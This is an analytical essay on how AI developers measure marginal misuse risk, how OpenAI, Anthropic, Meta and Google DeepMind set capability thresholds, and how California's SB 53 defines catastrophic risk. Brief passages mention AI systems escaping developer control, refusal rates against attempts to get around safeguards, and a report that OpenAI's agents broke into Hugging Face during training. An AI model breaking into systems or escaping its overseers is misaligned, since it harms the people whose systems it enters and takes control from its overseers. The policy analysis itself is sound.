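The case for relaxing a safeguard is that refusing to provide what is freely available elsewhere protects nobody. If 1,000 people ask a chatbot how a toxic industrial chemical behaves and one of them is planning an attack, he can ask another free chatbot. The refusal delays the other 999 or leaves them without an answer.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and it acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen. Still, a safety rule that only one company follows may change which company leads more than it reduces the danger.

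The argument for relaxing a safeguard depends on attackers being able to switch easily between models. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same when two models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. One model might help an attacker with planning and another with writing software, so the two could be more useful together than either alone.

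Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers, and only 40 know about the rival's model and can use it. If a well-known company removes the same safeguard, the other 60 gain access, and the number of people with dangerous help rises from 40 to 100. A second supplier also makes the problem harder to fix, because if the rival later repairs its filters, its users can move to the company that relaxed its own.

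A company also has to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, and rivals keep much of this secret. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not yet determine whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold. Judging a rival's model from outside is even harder, and a company has an incentive to conclude that the rival's safeguards are weak if that conclusion would save it money.

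Even accurate assessments can produce a race to the bottom. For example, three companies might have filters that stop 95, 90 and 60 of every 100 dangerous requests. The first could cite the third to justify relaxing its filter to 70, and the second could then cite the third to justify relaxing to 65. Both would still stop more than the third, but if all three companies receive the same number of dangerous requests, the total that gets through would rise from 55 to 105 in every 300. A company entering the market could then cite any of the three to justify a weak filter of its own.

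A comparison with rivals can also raise standards. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport principle that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Anthropic's commitment to try to match a competitor's better safeguards also pushes standards up. Such comparisons are dangerous when they use the least careful company as the baseline.

The exception makes little sense for accidents. If one company's chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second company's chatbot can still harm its own users by doing the same. A second model also adds to the risk that an AI system escapes its developer's control. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent.

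Relaxing a safeguard could also increase a company's legal exposure, because the company would struggle to call a danger unforeseeable after protecting against it for a year. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who inhales asbestos at five mines when exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator can correctly say that he would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

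The exception is therefore reasonable for a narrow kind of help that a well-known free tool already provides equally well. It is a much weaker reason to lower the protection around an entire model. Before relaxing a safeguard, a company should have evidence that the alternative exists and that attackers use it.

### Keeping track of the total

The simplest remedy is to report both baselines. In the laboratory example, the company would publish an uplift of 4 over internet search and 1.2 over the most helpful existing model. Readers could then judge whether withholding the model would achieve anything and how much AI in general had changed what novices can do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the less demanding recommendation that developers make clear which kind of baseline they used.

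*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* similarly recommends publishing results from both before and after safeguards are added, because either set can mislead on its own. If safeguards reduce the new model's success rate from 24 to 9 in 100, for example, its uplift over internet search falls from 4 to 1.5. The lower figure describes what ordinary users can get, and the higher one shows how much depends on the safeguards continuing to work. The main drawback of reporting more comparisons is that each one may require another group of volunteers.

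Another remedy is for every company to use the same past year as its baseline. An outside auditor could then compare a 2026 model with a 2024 one, or one company's results with another's, without knowing about rivals' private safeguards. With a moving baseline, a model's reported uplift can fall because someone else released a dangerous product.

A fixed year is harder to recreate as time passes. Evaluators can block AI tools during a trial, but volunteers may already have learned the subject with a chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company may not be able to keep to an old standard if its rivals ignore it. Evaluators could update the year at set intervals and publish results for both the old and new years.

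Neither remedy stops the total from rising. That would require a limit on cumulative risk. If regulators capped the total at 50 percent above its starting level, the first four models in the six-company example would pass, bringing the total to 146 units, but the fifth would fail because it would raise the total to 161. The fifth company could fairly object that its model adds the same percentage as the first. Regulators would have to decide whether to let early companies use up the permitted increase or require every company to strengthen its safeguards as the total approaches the limit.

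A cumulative limit also requires someone to measure the whole industry's risk, and no company can impose the limit on its competitors. Current estimates of total risk are too uncertain to support a precise limit, but regulators could start with a rougher rule, such as requiring an industry-wide review when novices using any available model succeed twice as often as they did in a fixed baseline year.

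### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy the weights and run the model privately. The developer cannot recall those copies, see what users do with them or stop someone from removing the safeguards through further training. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still add a filter later or withdraw the model.

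Published weights therefore permanently raise the post-AI baseline. If the third model in the six-company example were downloadable, the risk could stay near 133 units even if every other company withdrew its model. Later developers could cite that model as a reason their own safeguards would achieve little. Microsoft's February 2025 framework includes "currently available open-weights models" among the tools it uses for comparison.

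A post-AI baseline can miss the lasting effect of releasing a model's weights. Suppose a company's hosted model has faulty filters and lets 20 novices in 100 complete a dangerous task. A second developer then publishes the weights of an equally capable model. This model's measured uplift is 1, meaning no increase, because novices could already get the same help from the first. A month later the company repairs its filters, and the downloadable model becomes the only source of that help, so its release has made a temporary weakness permanent.

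The effect of published weights also depends on who can use them. The largest models need expensive hardware, so a government could run one easily, while a novice might need a company to host it. Williams and colleagues note that switching from a hosted model to a downloadable one can be relatively costly. So a developer should not assume that a downloadable model is part of every attacker's baseline.

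Comparing a model with downloadable ones makes the most sense when deciding how well to protect it against theft. Guarding a model's weights achieves little if anyone can legally download an equally capable model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies use this comparison when setting security for their weights. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code allows the same reasoning for safeguards against harmful use.

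A developer can't undo the publication of a model's weights, so that decision needs a stricter comparison than relaxing one filter. The developer should compare the model with the tools available in a fixed past year, and with those that would be available if rivals repaired their safeguards. If the model adds a great deal in either comparison, a competitor's currently weak safeguards are a poor reason to publish the weights.

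## The thresholds AI companies have set

After a company chooses what to compare its model with, it must decide how much extra ability should trigger safeguards. Developers set out these decisions as capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta word their thresholds differently, and the wording affects whether help that only speeds up a known harm counts towards a threshold.

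The documents change often. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Meta has replaced its February 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI still uses the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to develop the framework further. When it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. No replacement appears to have come out by early December.

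### Known harms and new ones

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

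This scale ranks speeding up existing kinds of harm below making new kinds possible. In hacking, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

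But the two levels don't correspond exactly to acceleration and enablement. OpenAI's High level for biology applies if a model helps "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This help may well be enablement, since the novice may have been unable to make the weapon before. OpenAI still ranks it below Critical because the weapon is already known, and the main danger is that familiar kinds of attack become more frequent. The Critical level applies if a model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a dangerous agent with laboratory equipment and no human involvement.

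Anthropic draws a similar line. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic (2026) revised this definition in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

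Anthropic's policy sets no threshold of hacking ability at which the company must act. Anthropic can still restrict a model that is good at hacking, and it reserves the right to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate.

It is reasonable to fear new weapons more than known ones, because doctors and police have experience only with existing dangers, and nobody can stockpile a vaccine for a disease that nobody has seen. But a known danger can still cause more expected harm. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-10 annual chance of a familiar kind of attack that kills 1,000 people, and a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of a new kind that kills a million. The familiar kind adds 100 expected deaths a year, and the new kind adds 10. OpenAI's order makes sense as a ranking of worst cases, but it isn't a ranking of expected harm.

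AI help that speeds up a harmful activity can also count as creating a new danger. Before OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger, it checks that the danger is "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. The outcome includes the scale, the cost and the kind of attacker. Suppose that breaking into a certain kind of company network used to take ten specialists and $1 million, and an AI system lets one person do it for $10,000. This can count as net new because nobody could have carried out the attack for $10,000 before, even though the attack itself is old. Meta uses almost the same test.

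Meta's framework is the most explicit about speed. It bases its thresholds on "threat scenarios", which are ways a model could help cause a catastrophe. Each hacking scenario describes a result that AI makes significantly cheaper or faster to achieve. One concerns flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. Even the scenario for new biological weapons depends on whether a group with extensive resources could "meaningfully accelerate" its work.

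Meta's framework on catastrophes also includes a scenario about very large-scale scams, in which systems run tens of thousands of realistic accounts and launder the money with little human help. The fraudster's 2,000 letters a day would fall far short of that.

Meta rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. It rates a model Critical if the model could do so while still in development, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. So Meta also treats enabling a threat as worse than accelerating one, but it still requires safeguards if the acceleration is large enough.

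### What a model can do and what harm follows

Some thresholds describe what a model can do, and others describe the harm that would follow. OpenAI's thresholds for hacking describe what a model can do, so a tester can measure whether it finds and exploits flaws without knowing anything about criminals. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets its misuse thresholds at uplift sufficient to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale, so an evaluator also has to estimate the number of attempts, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

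| Threshold | When it applies | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hacking (High) | The model removes bottlenecks to carrying out more attacks | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, biology (High) | The model helps novices create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | What a person can do with the model |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model significantly helps people with basic training make and use a known weapon | What a person can do with the model |
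| Meta (High) | The model could substantially contribute to a route to catastrophe | Harm, judged mainly by testing abilities |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | The uplift adds expected harm at a severe scale | Harm |

A model can cross a threshold defined by ability without crossing one defined by harm. Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own, and so meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. Suppose also that only ten government agencies want to attack such systems, and each already employs enough experts for every attack it plans. The model saves them wages, but the number of attacks, the success rate and the damage stay the same, so it adds no expected harm. If criminal groups without such experts then get the model, expected harm rises even though the model hasn't changed.

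*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that even a model that failed every attack test added heavily to losses from ordinary crimes such as phishing. A threshold based on advanced hacking ability would miss that model.

Safeguards can also reduce the risk that a dangerous ability leads to harm. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, Critical in hacking, but decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added monitoring and limited access to the most advanced hacking functions. Because safeguards can reduce risk, Meta assigns a model a danger level before adding them, then estimates the remaining risk before deciding whether to release it.

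A threshold based on a model's abilities is easier to test than one based on harm, and it doesn't require a company to predict what criminals will do. A harm threshold is closer to what people care about, but a company that wants to release a model can choose optimistic estimates. It is safer to require safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, and to use estimates of harm to decide how strong those safeguards must be.

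### AI research, where speed is the trigger

In most of these thresholds, speed matters because it allows more attacks. Companies treat AI research differently. Training the next model sooner harms nobody by itself, but new abilities could appear faster than a company can find and control their risks.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI research when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either of two signs. One is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is that a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation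 as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

Meta bases its threshold on how fast new models are developed compared with how fast they can be tested. One of its threat scenarios is that new abilities emerge faster than the organisation can evaluate them. Suppose a company needs six weeks to test each new model and can test only one at a time. It can easily keep up if there are 20 weeks between generations. But with four weeks between them, it trains six models in 24 weeks and finishes testing at most four. Meta's threshold sets no fixed speed, so a company could stay below it by testing faster as well as by slowing its research.

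A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The alternative test is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as double the usual rate. If progress normally increases effective scale ninefold each year, doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a much faster pace, five times the usual rate, but for only several months. Over a whole year, that pace would increase effective scale about 59,000-fold (9⁵).

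Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Suppose a research team spends five days writing code for each experiment and five days waiting for it to run. If AI halves the coding time, each experiment takes 7.5 days instead of 10, and the team works only a third faster. Even if coding took no time, the team would only double its pace. Readers had found Anthropic's earlier wording unclear on this point, and in April 2026 the company clarified that it meant doubling progress.

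Anthropic also has to decide whether AI caused the acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate anyone sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computers or generally better work. Finally, progress must look likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

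Suppose a company's models usually gain 10 points a year on some index and gain 20 this year. The company has also bought more computers and hired more people, and its past experience suggests that these alone would have raised the gain to 16. AI research tools would then account for 4 of the 10 extra points. Anthropic doesn't define what share is "substantial", so the company could defend either counting this share as substantial or not. It is also hard to divide the points between causes if the extra computers were worth buying only because AI could design enough experiments to use them.

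A company could test this more directly by randomly assigning some projects to teams that use last year's AI tools. That would be expensive, and many researchers might refuse, as METR's programmers did. Asking researchers how much time AI saves them is cheaper but unreliable, as METR's first trial showed. Anthropic's standard partly allows for this uncertainty, because it requires only a plausible link to automation rather than a proven one.

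### Deciding without proof

A company can wait for proof that a model has crossed a threshold before adding stronger safeguards, or it can add them unless it can show that the model hasn't. Companies usually describe the second approach as applying when they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon. A company that requires proof can release the model with ordinary safeguards, while one that follows the "cannot rule out" standard has to add stronger ones. The second standard treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, much like the statistical tests that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for safety trials.

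In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and use software, as having High capability in biology, although the company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had done something similar with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

The same standard can be a first step towards a firm decision. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use where the model could act through software tools. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level.

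OpenAI's evidence came from standard tests and expert-led testing. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In the expert-led testing, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

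OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" well-protected critical systems, while the evidence it published in that post mostly concerns browsers and one operating system. Nearly everyone depends on such software, so the decision is reasonable, but another company could have chosen High based on the same results. When the evidence is close to the threshold, it is better for a company to choose the stricter level, as OpenAI did.

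OpenAI had not updated its framework before this decision. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to do so before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. It had already paused some training that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its large training run on 28 August. OpenAI can argue that its September post specified the necessary safeguards, but it had said it would write them into the framework first.

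In November OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, its top rating of Critical, and released it only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Human experts have found flaws like these for decades, so much of the change is in how many one team can find. The Critical level therefore includes very large accelerations of existing work as well as new kinds of attack.

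Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and found no sustained doubling in the rate of AI progress. Reaching CB-2 would have had milder consequences than reaching OpenAI's Critical level. For CB-1, Anthropic keeps its existing protections, including filters that detect dangerous requests. For CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share recommendations with policymakers. Its policy doesn't require it to halt development at CB-2.

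Anthropic found AI research harder to judge. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold at the time, which concerned automating the work of entry-level researchers and was the lower of two levels set out in 2025. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model, so that its precautions would not depend entirely on this judgement.

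Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy. The current version has only the higher research threshold, full replacement of its researchers or a doubling of progress, although Anthropic acknowledges that an earlier or easier-to-measure threshold might be sensible. The rewrite removed the lower threshold, which had served as an early warning, just as Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below it. Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite, mainly that one company can't keep the whole industry safe.

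The "cannot rule out" standard needs a probability cutoff, because nobody can completely rule out that a model has a hidden ability. If a 20 percent chance is enough to require safeguards, a company still has to decide whether 2 percent or 0.2 percent is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published a figure. Without one, a company can say it has ruled out a danger when it is only fairly confident.

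### Vague words and missing numbers

The December 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which objected to an undefined "material uplift", criticised companies for using vague words, giving few numbers and judging themselves. The first criticism applies to much of the current wording. OpenAI asks whether help is "meaningful", Anthropic whether a model can "significantly" help, and Meta whether it could "substantially" contribute. Suppose an AI system raises the number of novices who succeed at a laboratory task from 6 in 100 to 9 in 100. Companies could disagree about whether that is significant, because it is a 50% increase but only three more people in every 100.

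The standards for safeguards have the same problem. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure of the 2025 version but objected that it mostly doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could reasonably describe a filter that stops 91 percent of dangerous requests or one that stops 99.9 percent.

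The companies have some good reasons for avoiding numbers. Anthropic argues that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is changing too fast. OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. It sets "indicative" scores for its automated tests in advance, but its advisers weigh all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. Meta prefers to define the catastrophes it wants to prevent, since these change less than models' abilities do. It also withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios for security reasons.

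Experience supports some of this caution. In its first policy, Anthropic promised a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in a model's scale. A year later, it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. A fixed score can also quickly become less useful. Astra would have crossed a threshold of 90 percent on ExploitBench, but the threshold could not distinguish Astra from any better model, and a high score might only mean that a model had seen the answers.

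These reasons count against letting one number settle the matter, but a company can still use a number to decide when to investigate further, as Meta does for hacking. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple break-in challenges. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent of them in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower". Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it High and won't release it in the planned form until Meta has finished harder tests on realistic systems. The bar is lower than it looks, because a model with only a 13 percent chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt would solve about 75 percent of them within ten independent attempts. A low bar is sensible for a first test because the harder tests can correct a false alarm.

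Companies also use numerical thresholds for their own research, probably because they can observe how fast they work. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and OpenAI's is a fivefold speedup. Companies have no comparable record of biological attacks with and without AI, but they could still set a numerical trigger for biology, such as a doubling of novices' success in a harmless laboratory trial. They could use it to begin a review without claiming to know how many attacks would follow.

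When a threshold is worded vaguely, it matters more that the company itself judges whether a model has reached it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the danger level. The Michael Dukakis Institute praised OpenAI's openness about Astra but objected that OpenAI wrote the threshold and the scale and also did the assessment. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for such assessments, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

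Outside checks are increasing. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and it can approve the reviewers. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The organisations' first assignments are mostly to assess whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring works, not whether a model is High or Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

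OpenAI has since proposed a series of capability thresholds for the whole industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8, and a better model has a lower score.

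A shared number would make it harder for a company to interpret its own threshold generously, but perplexity has serious limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity also doesn't measure uplift, since two models with the same score could give an attacker very different amounts of help if one refuses his requests.

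## How frontier AI laws define an AI system's contribution to harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish capability thresholds and follow their own safety frameworks, which companies had previously done voluntarily. New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same wording. Companies still choose their thresholds, but legislators defined the harm those thresholds must address. That definition affects whether help that only saves time counts as a contribution to it.

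SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 calculations. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

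- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both a specified kind of incident and a minimum amount of harm. Expert-level help with a weapon that could injure only ten people and do little damage would therefore not be a catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the amount of harm alongside the kinds of incident, which could suggest that any one of them is enough.

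The law doesn't define "expert-level assistance". The phrase describes the quality of the help, and the definition that contains it doesn't mention the user's skill or whether he could have managed alone. A model that did a weapons specialist's work in a day instead of a month could therefore count as providing such assistance, even if the user was a specialist himself. Tidying his notes probably would not count, however much time it saved him.

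For fraud and hacking, human oversight matters more than speed. The fraudster who sends 2,000 letters a day chooses his victims and answers their replies, so his fraud falls outside the definition. The law includes theft by false pretence, so an AI agent that ran a fraud alone could fall within the definition, but only if the loss exceeded $1 billion in a single incident.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 is harder to classify, because SB 53 doesn't specify how much supervision is "meaningful". A developer could plausibly argue that choosing targets and approving important steps, as the hackers did, is meaningful supervision. If so, speeding up a human hacker's work counts under the law only once the hacker has largely stopped supervising it.

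### Contributing and enabling

SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute" either. Contribution is usually a weaker requirement than but-for causation, and the US Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Burrage*. Suppose a group is planning an attack that would kill 60 people, and a model's expert-level help lets it strike in May instead of June. If SB 53 follows that distinction, the developer could not escape the definition merely by showing that the attack would have happened anyway. "Materially" presumably excludes trivial help, but the law doesn't specify whether saving a month is enough.

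Judges have disagreed about the same phrase in copyright law. In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a federal appeals court held that card companies had not materially contributed to infringement by processing payments for websites that sold stolen pictures. One of its reasons was that the infringement could continue without the payments. A dissenting judge thought processing the payments was a material contribution. Courts do not have to apply copyright rules to SB 53, but a developer could cite the majority's reasoning if its model had only made an attack quicker.

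An earlier California bill, SB 1047, instead referred to "critical harm" that a model "caused or materially enabled". The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry. Newsom himself said the bill singled out large, expensive models without considering how risky their uses were.

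"Contribute" covers acceleration more naturally than "enabled", which can mean "made possible". Under that reading, a developer could have argued that a faster route to a known weapon enabled nothing. A court might have rejected that argument, because people also use "enable" for help that makes something easier.

The consequences under SB 1047 would have been much more serious, however, because it would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. SB 53 contains no such ban, so uncertainty about a word affects what a developer must assess and disclose rather than whether it may release a model.

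### Six weeks of reading in an hour

SB 53 excludes risks posed by information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". Suppose a man could gather the information for a dangerous project from 60 public documents in six weeks, but a model gives it to him in an hour as a single set of instructions suited to his budget and skills. It is unclear whether the exclusion applies.

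SB 53's exclusion applies if only the facts have to be public. The words "information" and "publicly accessible" favour this reading, since every fact appears in a public document and the law doesn't mention the time needed to find it. The history of SB 1047 also gives it some support. That bill's exclusion concerned information "reasonably" accessible to "an ordinary person". SB 53 omits those words, which a court could have used to consider how hard the search was.

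If the form of the answer matters as well, the exclusion does not apply, because no public document resembles the finished instructions. The phrase "substantially similar form" favours this reading, because it would have little purpose if it were enough for each fact to be public. The singular "a source" also suggests that the information should be available in one place, but this is weak evidence, because under California's codes the singular generally includes the plural. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which is a reason to read the exclusions narrowly.

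The model may also supply information that the documents lack, such as which of them to trust where they contradict each other. In the laboratory trial near Boston, some novices used the wrong pieces of DNA. Advice that corrected this mistake could have helped them more than the time it saved.

The reading that gives weight to form is more convincing when an answer is tailored to one person. An answer that merely repeats a textbook chapter should fall within the exclusion on either reading. Many answers are between these two cases, such as a translation of a public article or a summary of three articles.

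Similarity of form is also a poor measure of how much time a model saves. If a model found an obscure public document that would have taken someone months to locate, and reproduced it exactly, the exclusion would probably still apply. It might not apply to original instructions that saved only an afternoon.

Some law firms' summaries omit the requirement about form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the excluded information as "already publicly available", and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) refers to "publicly accessible information". Davis Polk shortens New York's exclusion in the same way. A company that relied on these summaries could exclude the six-week case without noticing that the statute itself might not exclude it.

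The words "other than a foundation model" prevent a developer from citing a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answer. SB 53's baseline for information is therefore what people can get without AI models. But if someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, even though a model wrote the text. A developer could then cite that page to argue that the law excludes the same answer when its own model gives it.

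The exclusion covers only information. It would not apply to an AI agent that ordered materials or operated laboratory equipment, even if the instructions it followed were public.

### Who will settle the meaning

No court or regulator appears to have decided how to treat the six-week case. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California as in the early stages of implementing SB 53. Open questions include how detailed companies' frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover.

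Only the state's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* reported in September 2026 that the attorney general was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it reported no enforcement action. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

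The issue might first reach a judge through an employment dispute. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that these protections include a private right to sue. If a company dismissed an employee for reporting the six-week case, the judge might have to interpret the exclusion, but could avoid doing so by ruling that the employee had reasonable cause to think the risk counted as catastrophic.

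Until then, developers must interpret the exclusion themselves. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that openly excluded the six-week case on legal advice would therefore have little reason to fear a penalty for a false statement.

### Harm spread over many incidents

SB 53 counts harm from one incident at a time, so it can miss very large totals. If AI agents commit a million frauds in a year without supervision and take $2,000 each time, the victims lose $2 billion, but no single fraud reaches the statutory amount of $1 billion. Similarly, 20 attacks that each kill three people cause 60 deaths without meeting the casualty requirement, which a single attack that kills 51 people would meet.

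An earlier draft covered more of these cases. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If one gang had run all one million frauds, a court might have treated them as one scheme. The draft still would not have covered 10,000 unrelated gangs that each took $200,000.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the draft also required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. By September 2025 the number was 50, so the final law covers smaller disasters than the draft. It also covers fewer kinds of repeated harm.

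The law does not define "incident", and for some attacks it will be hard to tell whether they are one incident or several. A malicious program that spread by itself and disabled thousands of companies in one day would probably be one incident, but a million separate conversations with fraud victims over a year probably would not, even if the same AI system conducted them all.

This matters because acceleration often produces many crimes of ordinary size, such as the phishing and email fraud that dominate the estimates in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Much of that crime also involves human supervision, which is a separate reason SB 53 doesn't cover it.

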